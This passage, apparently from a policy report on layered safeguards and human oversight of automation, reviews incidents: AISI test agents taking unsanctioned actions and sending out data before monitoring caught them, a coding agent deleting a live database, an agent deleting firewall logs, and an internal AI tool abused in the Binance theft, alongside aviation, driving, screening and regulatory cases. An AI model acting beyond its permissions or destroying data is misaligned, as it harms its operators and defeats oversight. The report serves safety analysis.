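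The maintainer's refusal looks much better than the result of the experiment in which only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command, but the maintainer had some advantages. The code came from outside the project and couldn't be added without approval. Refusing it also didn't hold up the maintainer's own work, whereas a developer who refuses an agent's command has to find another way to finish the job. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since even a reviewer who catches only 1 in 10 such attempts has a 10% chance of catching the first one.

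AISI's own layers did less well. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice unusual outgoing data until the 28th. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Detection was slow because the alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had nothing in place to watch the agents' actions during the test.

AISI had also kept the agents in virtual machines, separate from its other systems. No agent broke out, but according to AISI none tried, so the incident provides hardly any evidence about how strong that barrier is.

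Two of the failures came from assumptions about the models. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave safely needed that instruction. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access when it tested earlier models, and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. Likewise, when a utility replaces the model in its dosing system, its old estimates of how the layers perform may no longer apply.

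### The theft from Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies it. Binance published its preliminary findings five days after the loss. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the sequence of events.

In June an engineer on the team that manages Binance's cryptocurrency wallets installed a tampered version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords. Detection worked, but by then the attackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

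In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and invited him to interviews with an invented company. He ran its "coding test" on his work computer, where the security software missed the malware in the test. On 20 October the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into two wallet engineers' computers. One held a token for installing programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later, the attackers used the token to run a script against the service that signs transactions.

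Binance's *Security Incident Update* from the first night reported no evidence that anyone had stolen a private key, the secret number that authorises transfers from a wallet. The attackers didn't need a key because the signing service had the authority to move the money and acted on their requests. This made it a confused deputy, like the update agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider. Any limits the service had on transfer size were too loose to prevent a loss of billions.

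The attackers first emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. Binance noticed and suspended withdrawals, but the transfers continued. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) explains that the attackers had used the signing service to create separate authorisations that moved funds outside the normal withdrawal system. Binance had to develop a procedure for cancelling these authorisations, and the last theft came almost four hours after the first.

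Railway's delay and Binance's suspension failed in much the same way, because each covered the usual route but left another open. An organisation that relies on a stop control should list every way the system can act and test the control against each one.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that around $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. That is about 45% of the total. Much of this protection came from other companies. *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on the first day Circle froze more than $800 million and Tether more than $1.5 billion. Both issue digital currencies tied to the dollar and can block the coins they issue, but Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this. Binance also promised to cover its customers' losses,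 which protects the customers but doesn't reduce the total loss.

It is hard to say how much the AI tool mattered. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new part of the attack. Every other step used a familiar technique, such as a fake recruiter or a stolen password, and none required an AI model. He thinks security experts have given a lot of thought to attackers using their own AI but too little to attackers using the victim's.

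Segal wasn't part of the investigation, and his company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, but his interpretation is consistent with the sequence of events that Binance published. It is unclear from press accounts of the findings what the tool did for the attackers. They may have benefited from it being an AI system, which can follow instructions from anyone who reaches it, or any internal program with the same access might have worked just as well. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

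Segal also considers the token too broad. He says the entire attack would have been prevented if the engineer had run the coding test in a disposable virtual machine, which would have cost nothing, instead of directly on their computer. The member of the public in the AISI case took roughly this precaution.

### Why incident collections can't give failure rates

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, and it is tempting to calculate from them how often each safeguard fails. For that, an analyst needs two numbers:

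failure rate of a layer = times it failed ÷ times it was needed

Collections contain some of the failures and almost none of the successes. Suppose that coding agents at various companies try to delete a live database 1,000 times in a year. Restricted logins block 990 of these attempts. In eight of the other ten cases, staff restore a backup within the hour and tell nobody. In the last two the backup fails as well, and the founders complain in public. (These numbers are invented.)

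| Layer | Times needed | Times it failed | True failure rate | Failure rate among public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted login | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 100% |
| Backup | 10 | 2 | 20% | 100% |

Even when a company publishes its successes, the numbers are hard to use. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026 before the theft. If the theft is counted as the one failure in 58, the failure rate would be 1.7%, but Binance decides what counts as a threat and can't count intrusions it hasn't discovered. The June infection could count as a success or a failure, since Binance removed the malware but the attackers kept what they had learned. The rate also leaves out the size of the loss, which in this case matters far more than the number of attacks.

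People also have reasons to report some incidents and not others. Crane needed Railway's help and wanted to warn its other customers, and his post had more than 6.8 million views within days. An employee in the position of Binance's second engineer has a reason to stay quiet because, as Segal points out, reporting such an infection means admitting to looking for another job on a company laptop. Segal has no information that this delayed anything at Binance, but he recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish people who come forward.

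The records can also be out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss". A report in the AI Incident Database, another public collection, describes PocketOS working from its three-month-old backup and expecting weeks of repairs. Both match Crane's first post, which he wrote before Railway recovered the data. Disasters attract more attention than the recoveries that follow, so collections of early reports tend to make backups look less effective than they are.

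Companies that sell safeguards publish their own tallies of AI incidents. These have the same gaps, and the companies benefit if the totals look alarming. The tallies are mainly useful for finding first-hand accounts.

A rising number of reports is also ambiguous, because it could mean that safeguards are getting worse, that more companies use agents, or that journalists have become more interested. To learn how often a layer fails, a company has to log each time the layer was needed or test it deliberately. AISI could report its result as a share of runs because it knew how many runs it had started.

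Individual cases are still good evidence that a particular failure is possible, and a single case is enough to disprove a claim that two layers are independent. Cases can also reveal protection that nobody had planned for. PocketOS didn't know about the backup that saved its data, AISI depended on a stranger's judgement, and Binance depended on other companies to freeze the stolen money.

| Case | Layers that failed or were missing | Layers that held | What limited the loss |
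|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | Written rules for the agent, separation of test and live systems, narrow token, delay on deletions through the API, backups on the same volume | Disaster backup at another site | Railway recovered the data, but only after more than 30 hours of disruption |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Check of the installation, e-mail warnings, position limit, first rollback | None in the first 45 minutes | Staff finally stopped the software |
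| AISI, 2026 | Models' safety training, restrictions on internet access, live monitoring of the test | Outside maintainer's review, general security monitoring, shutdown of all runs | The maintainer refused the code, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert |
| Binance, 2026 | Security software on one computer, access controls on the AI tool, narrow token, suspension of withdrawals | Detection of the June infection, secrecy of the private keys | Other companies helped to freeze or intercept about 45% of the stolen assets |

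## What has experience with cars, aircraft, medicine and weapons shown?

Hardly anyone counts how often safeguards stop a coding agent, but some other uses of automation are much better documented. Governments investigate fatal crashes in detail, American operators of driverless cars have to report collisions, and a screening programme can find out which cancers it missed by waiting two years.

### A test car and its safety driver

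On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. An employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

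| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back from braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
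| 0.02 | Gives up control | Begins to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

Uber had added the one-second wait because false alarms might make the car brake hard for no reason. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second, and the software didn't warn the driver until the second had passed. If even the hardest braking it was permitted to use couldn't prevent a collision, the software slowed the car only gently, though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber relied on the safety driver in such emergencies.

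She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which is close to the average takeover time in driving experiments. If she had been watching the road, she would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but the margin would have been small.

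Long periods without trouble make this kind of inattention likely. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this driver had completed it 73 times with the software in control. Five months earlier, Uber had also removed the second employee from its test cars. A camera recorded the remaining driver, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could have worked without the safety driver, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal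 sensors, but track tests with a dummy by Thatcham Research, a British research centre, also found that the standard car either avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

Uber later changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It also brought back the second employee, installed a camera that alerts a driver who looks away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

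### Driverless taxis and their remote staff

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, these taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas. The company compares the number of crashes they have had with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
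|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | −82% |
| A pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but the crash counts come from reports that the US road safety regulator requires, and anyone can download the data. The human injury figure is corrected for the about 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

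The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the data can't show how the cars compare with a careful, sober driver. The results apply to surface streets in cities with hardly any snow. They can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, and one would expect only three or four deaths over the distance in the comparison. Some of the human drivers also had older cars with fewer safety features, but this probably explains little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021.

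The cars can request help from remote staff with an unusual scene, such as a road closure. The staff answer questions and can suggest a path, but the car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes. The staff can't prevent a collision that is two seconds away. Their job is much easier than the one Uber gave its safety driver, because the car can usually wait for an answer.

Waiting for help causes problems when many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent staff a request to confirm this. Waymo had enough staff for ordinary days but too few for an event that affected the whole fleet. The requests piled up, cars stood still in the road, and the company suspended its service.

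Stopping or pulling over isn't always safe either. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the type of collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about six metres. This happened within seconds, too quickly for anyone monitoring remotely to understand the scene and intervene.

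### One sensor and two pilots

In the Boeing 737 MAX, a single sensor could set off a dangerous movement that only the pilots could stop. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which tend to push its nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. The plane has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

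On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flying from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. The false reading caused MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

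Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond correctly within a few seconds. But before the first crash it hadn't told them that MCAS existed, and its simulator tests left out the other alarms that a broken sensor would cause. On both flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds. This was a common-cause failure, because the same faulty reading started the dangerous movement and made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong.

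Pilots could sometimes provide the protection that Boeing expected. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same plane. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail back into position by hand.

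American authorities grounded the plane for 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. Two sensors aren't enough to identify which reading is wrong, but that isn't necessary because the plane can fly without MCAS. Boeing also limited how far the software can move the tail, so that pilots can always overcome it.

### Warnings that pilots can follow

Aircraft collision-avoidance systems also depend on pilots responding within seconds, and they have a much better record. The system on each airliner exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they could meet. About 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate their instructions so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Pilots practise the response and should begin it within five seconds.

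Two mid-air collisions over California, in 1978 and 1986, killed more than 220 people. The United States has required collision-avoidance systems on large airliners since the end of 1993, and none of its large airliners had a fatal mid-air collision in the next 31 years. Better air traffic control probably contributed, and such collisions were already rare.

The collision-avoidance system works partly because it is separate from the air traffic controller, whose mistake may have brought the aircraft together. This separation helps only if pilots know which instruction to follow. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, a Russian crew got an automated instruction to climb while a controller told them to descend. They followed the controller. The other crew followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the collision killed 71 people. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow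 the system even if a controller contradicts it.

The collision-avoidance system on aircraft also has gaps. In 2006, a business jet and an airliner collided over Brazil, killing 154 people. The jet's transponder, the radio device that reports its position and height, was not transmitting, so neither crew got a warning. Near the ground, the system stops telling pilots to climb or descend, because a sudden descent there could cause a crash. An airliner and an army helicopter collided at such a height over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

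### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could help decide which mammograms need both. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software scored each examination for risk, then sent those with a low or intermediate score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, but a radiologist still read every examination.

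Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to screening by the usual two readers. They followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, either because screening missed them or because they appeared later. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

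| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening also cut the number of readings by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader, so an examination needed about 1.1 readings on average instead of 2, which is consistent with that cut.

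The interval cancers are the strictest test, because they include the cancers that AI and radiologists both missed. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, a 12% difference that could easily be chance, since the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

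The benefit of the extra detections to patients is less clear. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, and most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have harmed the woman. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

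Results from ordinary use look similar. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and doctors called back about the same share of women in both groups for more tests. In Denmark, with AI, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

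These results look much better than those of the earlier mammogram experiment, but that experiment tested radiologists with deliberately wrong suggestions, while MASAI measured the whole process with the software's natural errors. Radiologists in MASAI may still have trusted some wrong low scores, but the programme gained more from good scores than it lost from wrong ones. It also kept the second reader for the examinations most likely to show cancer.

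### Patriot missiles in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks targets by radar and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed them all. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people.

The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. British investigators found that its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal could have revealed the mistake by marking the aircraft as friendly, but it had probably failed. The battery also didn't yet have the communications link that would have shown the crew the wider picture of the air war. The crew had about a minute to decide and believed that they were under attack. Ten days later,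 the system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had been trained to trust it. The board also pointed to the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each Iraqi missile the batteries engaged. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by that much, even a low error rate can produce a large share of false alarms, as it can with rare harmful commands. Two of the eleven targets the Patriots engaged were friendly.

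### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles struck a primary school in the town of Minab, killing mostly children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations mission that reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The American military was using Maven, a Palantir system that analyses intelligence and helps staff to select targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of what went wrong, which included flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline goes further than the evidence, because Bloomberg's sources were officials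 involved in an unpublished review and they described AI as one cause among several.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). He also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

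Even if all these statements are true, they don't show that the human check was any good. If the system recommended a target from old images and an officer then checked it against the same images, the officer would probably have approved it. A separate, recent image could have revealed the mistake. The public doesn't know what the person who approved the strike saw, how long they had to decide, or whether they could easily have refused.

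Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is one target every 86 seconds, but the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target. A single officer approving all of them that day could have spent at most 86 seconds on each on average, while 100 teams working in parallel could each have spent almost two and a half hours per target. Planners may also have examined many of the targets long before the war.

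The official inquiry could settle some of this. It began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings, as reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months but officials would hold it back until after the elections on 3 November. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

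### What separates the good records?

Human oversight has worked better where people had some combination of enough time, regular feedback, a clear role and a source of evidence that didn't share the automation's faults.

| Case | Time to respond | Feedback on mistakes | The person's role | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car | 2 to 4 seconds if attentive | Video that supervisors rarely watched | Watch for hours and take over without warning | The driver's own view of the road, and Volvo's braking, which was off |
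| Waymo's remote staff | Usually as long as the car can wait | Reports of all serious crashes | Answer the car's questions | Little, as staff rely on the car's cameras |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Seconds | One serious warning, the day before the first crash | Diagnose a fault that Boeing hadn't described | A second sensor that MCAS didn't use |
| Collision avoidance | 15 to 35 seconds | Regular simulator practice | Follow one simple instruction | Separate from air traffic control |
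| MASAI | No emergency | Two years of follow-up | Read every image | The radiologist's own reading |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute | Few real engagements to learn from | Stop a largely automatic system | Identification signal and data link, neither working |
| Minab | Unknown | An unpublished inquiry | Reportedly, make the final decision | Unknown |

How much time people have seems to matter less than how much they have to work out in that time. Pilots who get a collision warning have less time than the Patriot crew had, but they don't need to judge whether the warning is right. They carry out a practised response that is very unlikely to make things worse. The Patriot crew had to judge the warning, and a wrong decision either way could kill people.

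In the most successful arrangements, people also spend less time watching a reliable machine for rare failures, which is the job they do worst. Waymo's remote staff answer questions, and Swedish radiologists actively read images. But Waymo could remove the safety driver only because its software drives well without one, so its record is mainly evidence for good automation. An organisation with a weaker system can't expect the same results from copying Waymo's staffing.

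Seven cases can't prove that these features caused the difference. The successes also come from tasks that people and machines repeat many thousands of times under similar conditions, which makes mistakes easier to count and correct. Chlorine dosing is fairly similar, since the operator has hours to respond and regular laboratory samples show whether the dose was right. A coding agent gets a new task each time, and a bad command may not cause visible trouble for weeks, so its reviewers would find it much harder to learn from their mistakes.

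## What do official guidance and law ask for?

Two documents from government cyber security agencies give detailed advice on connecting AI to consequential systems, but neither is binding. The European Union's AI Act will legally require human oversight for some of these systems, but not before December 2027. American rules mostly set limits on results, such as the level of chlorine in water, and apply whether a person or a machine is in control.

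### Advice for plants that use AI

In their December 2025 principles, CISA and eight partner agencies advise owners to learn about the risks of AI and train their staff. They also advise owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing an AI system.

If the owner goes ahead, the agencies advise limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They don't specify a limit. The plant at Hwaseong, where AI sets the chlorine dose with minimal human involvement, seems hard to reconcile with this advice.

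Owners should also decide in advance when to return to conventional control. A water works might switch back whenever the AI system's prediction of the chlorine level is wrong by more than 0.3 milligrams per litre three times in a row. (This rule is invented, as the agencies leave the figures to the owner.)

Adding AI also creates new ways for a plant to fail, so the agencies want owners to revise their safety procedures and incident plans. The plans should cover how staff bypass or replace the AI system and how they respond if someone attacks it. The agencies also want staff to practise checking the system's output against other evidence, including what they can see, hear and feel.

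The agencies illustrate their advice with an imaginary company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims for 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and limits data traffic to 80% of network capacity. But it requires only that false alarms be "rare", and sets no limit on how many failures the system may miss. An owner who copied this example could measure whether the system saved money, but would have no figure for deciding whether it was reliable enough.

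### Advice for AI agents

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners issued stricter guidance. They advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. They also advised organisations to extend an agent's access and independence in stages, and to reduce both after failures.

The agencies say a person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should wait until someone has reviewed them. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest approval by several AI agents, and for high-stakes actions, approval by a person as well. Adding a person may help less than expected, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands that its automated reviewer missed.

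The PocketOS case shows why it is necessary both to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to require approval for high-impact actions. The agent was doing low-risk, routine work on a test system when it found a token that could delete the live database.

Many organisations are probably already not following this advice, since the agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The online shop isn't following it either, because its coding agent can log in to live customer data. Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. A shop that did this would accept a 48-hour delay on deletions even if it slowed the agent down.

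### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy of the amended law, covers the design of the system. The provider must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

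- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The words "in a safe state" matter at a water works, where simply switching off the chlorine would be dangerous.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough. It sets a number of overseers only for identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

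The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents immediately. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

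Article 26 covers much of what Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs. Authority gives the overseer power, competence and training give knowledge, and support could include the breaks and manageable workload needed for self-control. The article does not cover their fourth condition, fitting intentions. A company could appoint trained staff with full authority and still reward them for approving quickly, as happened with the Robodebt notices.

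The duty on automation bias is weaker still, because it covers only awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The experiments described earlier partly support this criticism, because warnings helped somewhat but physicians who had training on AI could still be misled by its errors.

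### Which systems do the EU duties cover?

AI in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act only if its provider intends it to be a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a narrow gateway.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the amendment's introduction, a system intended solely for efficiency, automation or convenience has no safety function, and the provider determines the intended purpose.

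It is unclear whether this covers the system that sets the chlorine dose. *Recital 55*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. That fits a chlorine alarm better than the dosing system, although the dosing system can do more harm. But disinfection exists to protect health, and a failure would endanger it, so the dosing system is probably covered. A supplier that markets it as a way to save chemicals could still argue that the duties don't apply.

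Draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classify AI that senses water pressure or adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. They exclude AI that warns a control room about a coming power cut, partly because a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage. This reasoning leaves out missed warnings, which people find harder to notice than false ones.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) classify AI that detects anomalies in a power grid by how it is used. It is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it only flags anomalies for an operator to check. The same system could easily do both. These examples may still change. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

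The amendment also postponed the duties for critical infrastructure by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

| System | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a water works or power grid | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that helps radiologists read mammograms | Yes, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a factory machine | Not directly, but the Commission must add matching design requirements to the machinery rules | 2 August 2028 |
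| Driving software in a car, or flight software in an airliner | Not directly, but the EU is to build the design requirements into rules for each sector | No single date |
| The online shop's coding agent | No | |
| Military targeting system | No, as the Act excludes military uses | |

For factory machines, the amendment carries over the design requirements in Article 14 but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. General workplace safety law still applies, but the AI Act won't require a factory to appoint competent overseers with the authority to intervene.

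The EU delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, so providers have no official standard for overseeing a system "effectively".

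Older designs get a further exemption. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A dosing system first sold in November 2027 could therefore go into another plant in 2029 without the required oversight features. This also gives providers a reason to put off design changes, including ones that would make the system safer. (The Act's original text requires systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030 in any case, which may include some waterworks.)

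### What do American rules require?

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. Some states have their own rules. Montana, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires organisations to write a risk management policy if AI controls their critical infrastructure. Most binding rules come from sector regulators, and many of these rules are older than today's AI.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets minimum and maximum levels for chlorine in drinking water. At plants that treat river water, the level in water entering the pipes must not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. In the pipes, the average over a year must not exceed 4 milligrams per litre. Checking these limits is far easier than checking whether someone oversees a system effectively.

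An annual average is a poor safeguard against a sudden error, though. If the water contained 1 milligram per litre all year except for one day at 40, the average would be only about 1.1. The limit protects people from long-term exposure, so a utility still needs its own alarms and automatic shutoffs to catch a short spike.

A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their automated systems and prepare an emergency plan. They must review both every five years. Utilities certify to the EPA that they have done this, but they don't have to submit the assessment itself. In 2023 the agency told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after three states and two water industry associations sued.

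Federal guidelines from 1999 call for states to certify the staff who make treatment decisions that affect public health. The guidelines were written for human staff, so they do not specify who makes the decision when an AI system sets the dose and an operator only watches.

The stock market rule that Knight Capital broke relies on automatic limits rather than on a person to notice a bad order. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these limits. It must review how well they work at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they meet the rule. The regulator lets the broker choose the size of the limits, but an inspector can test whether the software enforces them.

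### Where the texts conflict

| Text | Binding? | Main demand about control | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners, 2025 | No | Limit AI's active control without a human in the loop | None for safety |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 2026 | No | Keep agents to low-risk tasks, and require approval for high-impact actions | None |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Competent people must be able to override and stop the system | Logs for six months, two people for remote identification |
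| EPA chlorine limits | Yes | None, because the limits apply to the water | 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre |
| American market access rule | Yes | Software must block orders above a limit | A limit that the broker sets, with a yearly review |

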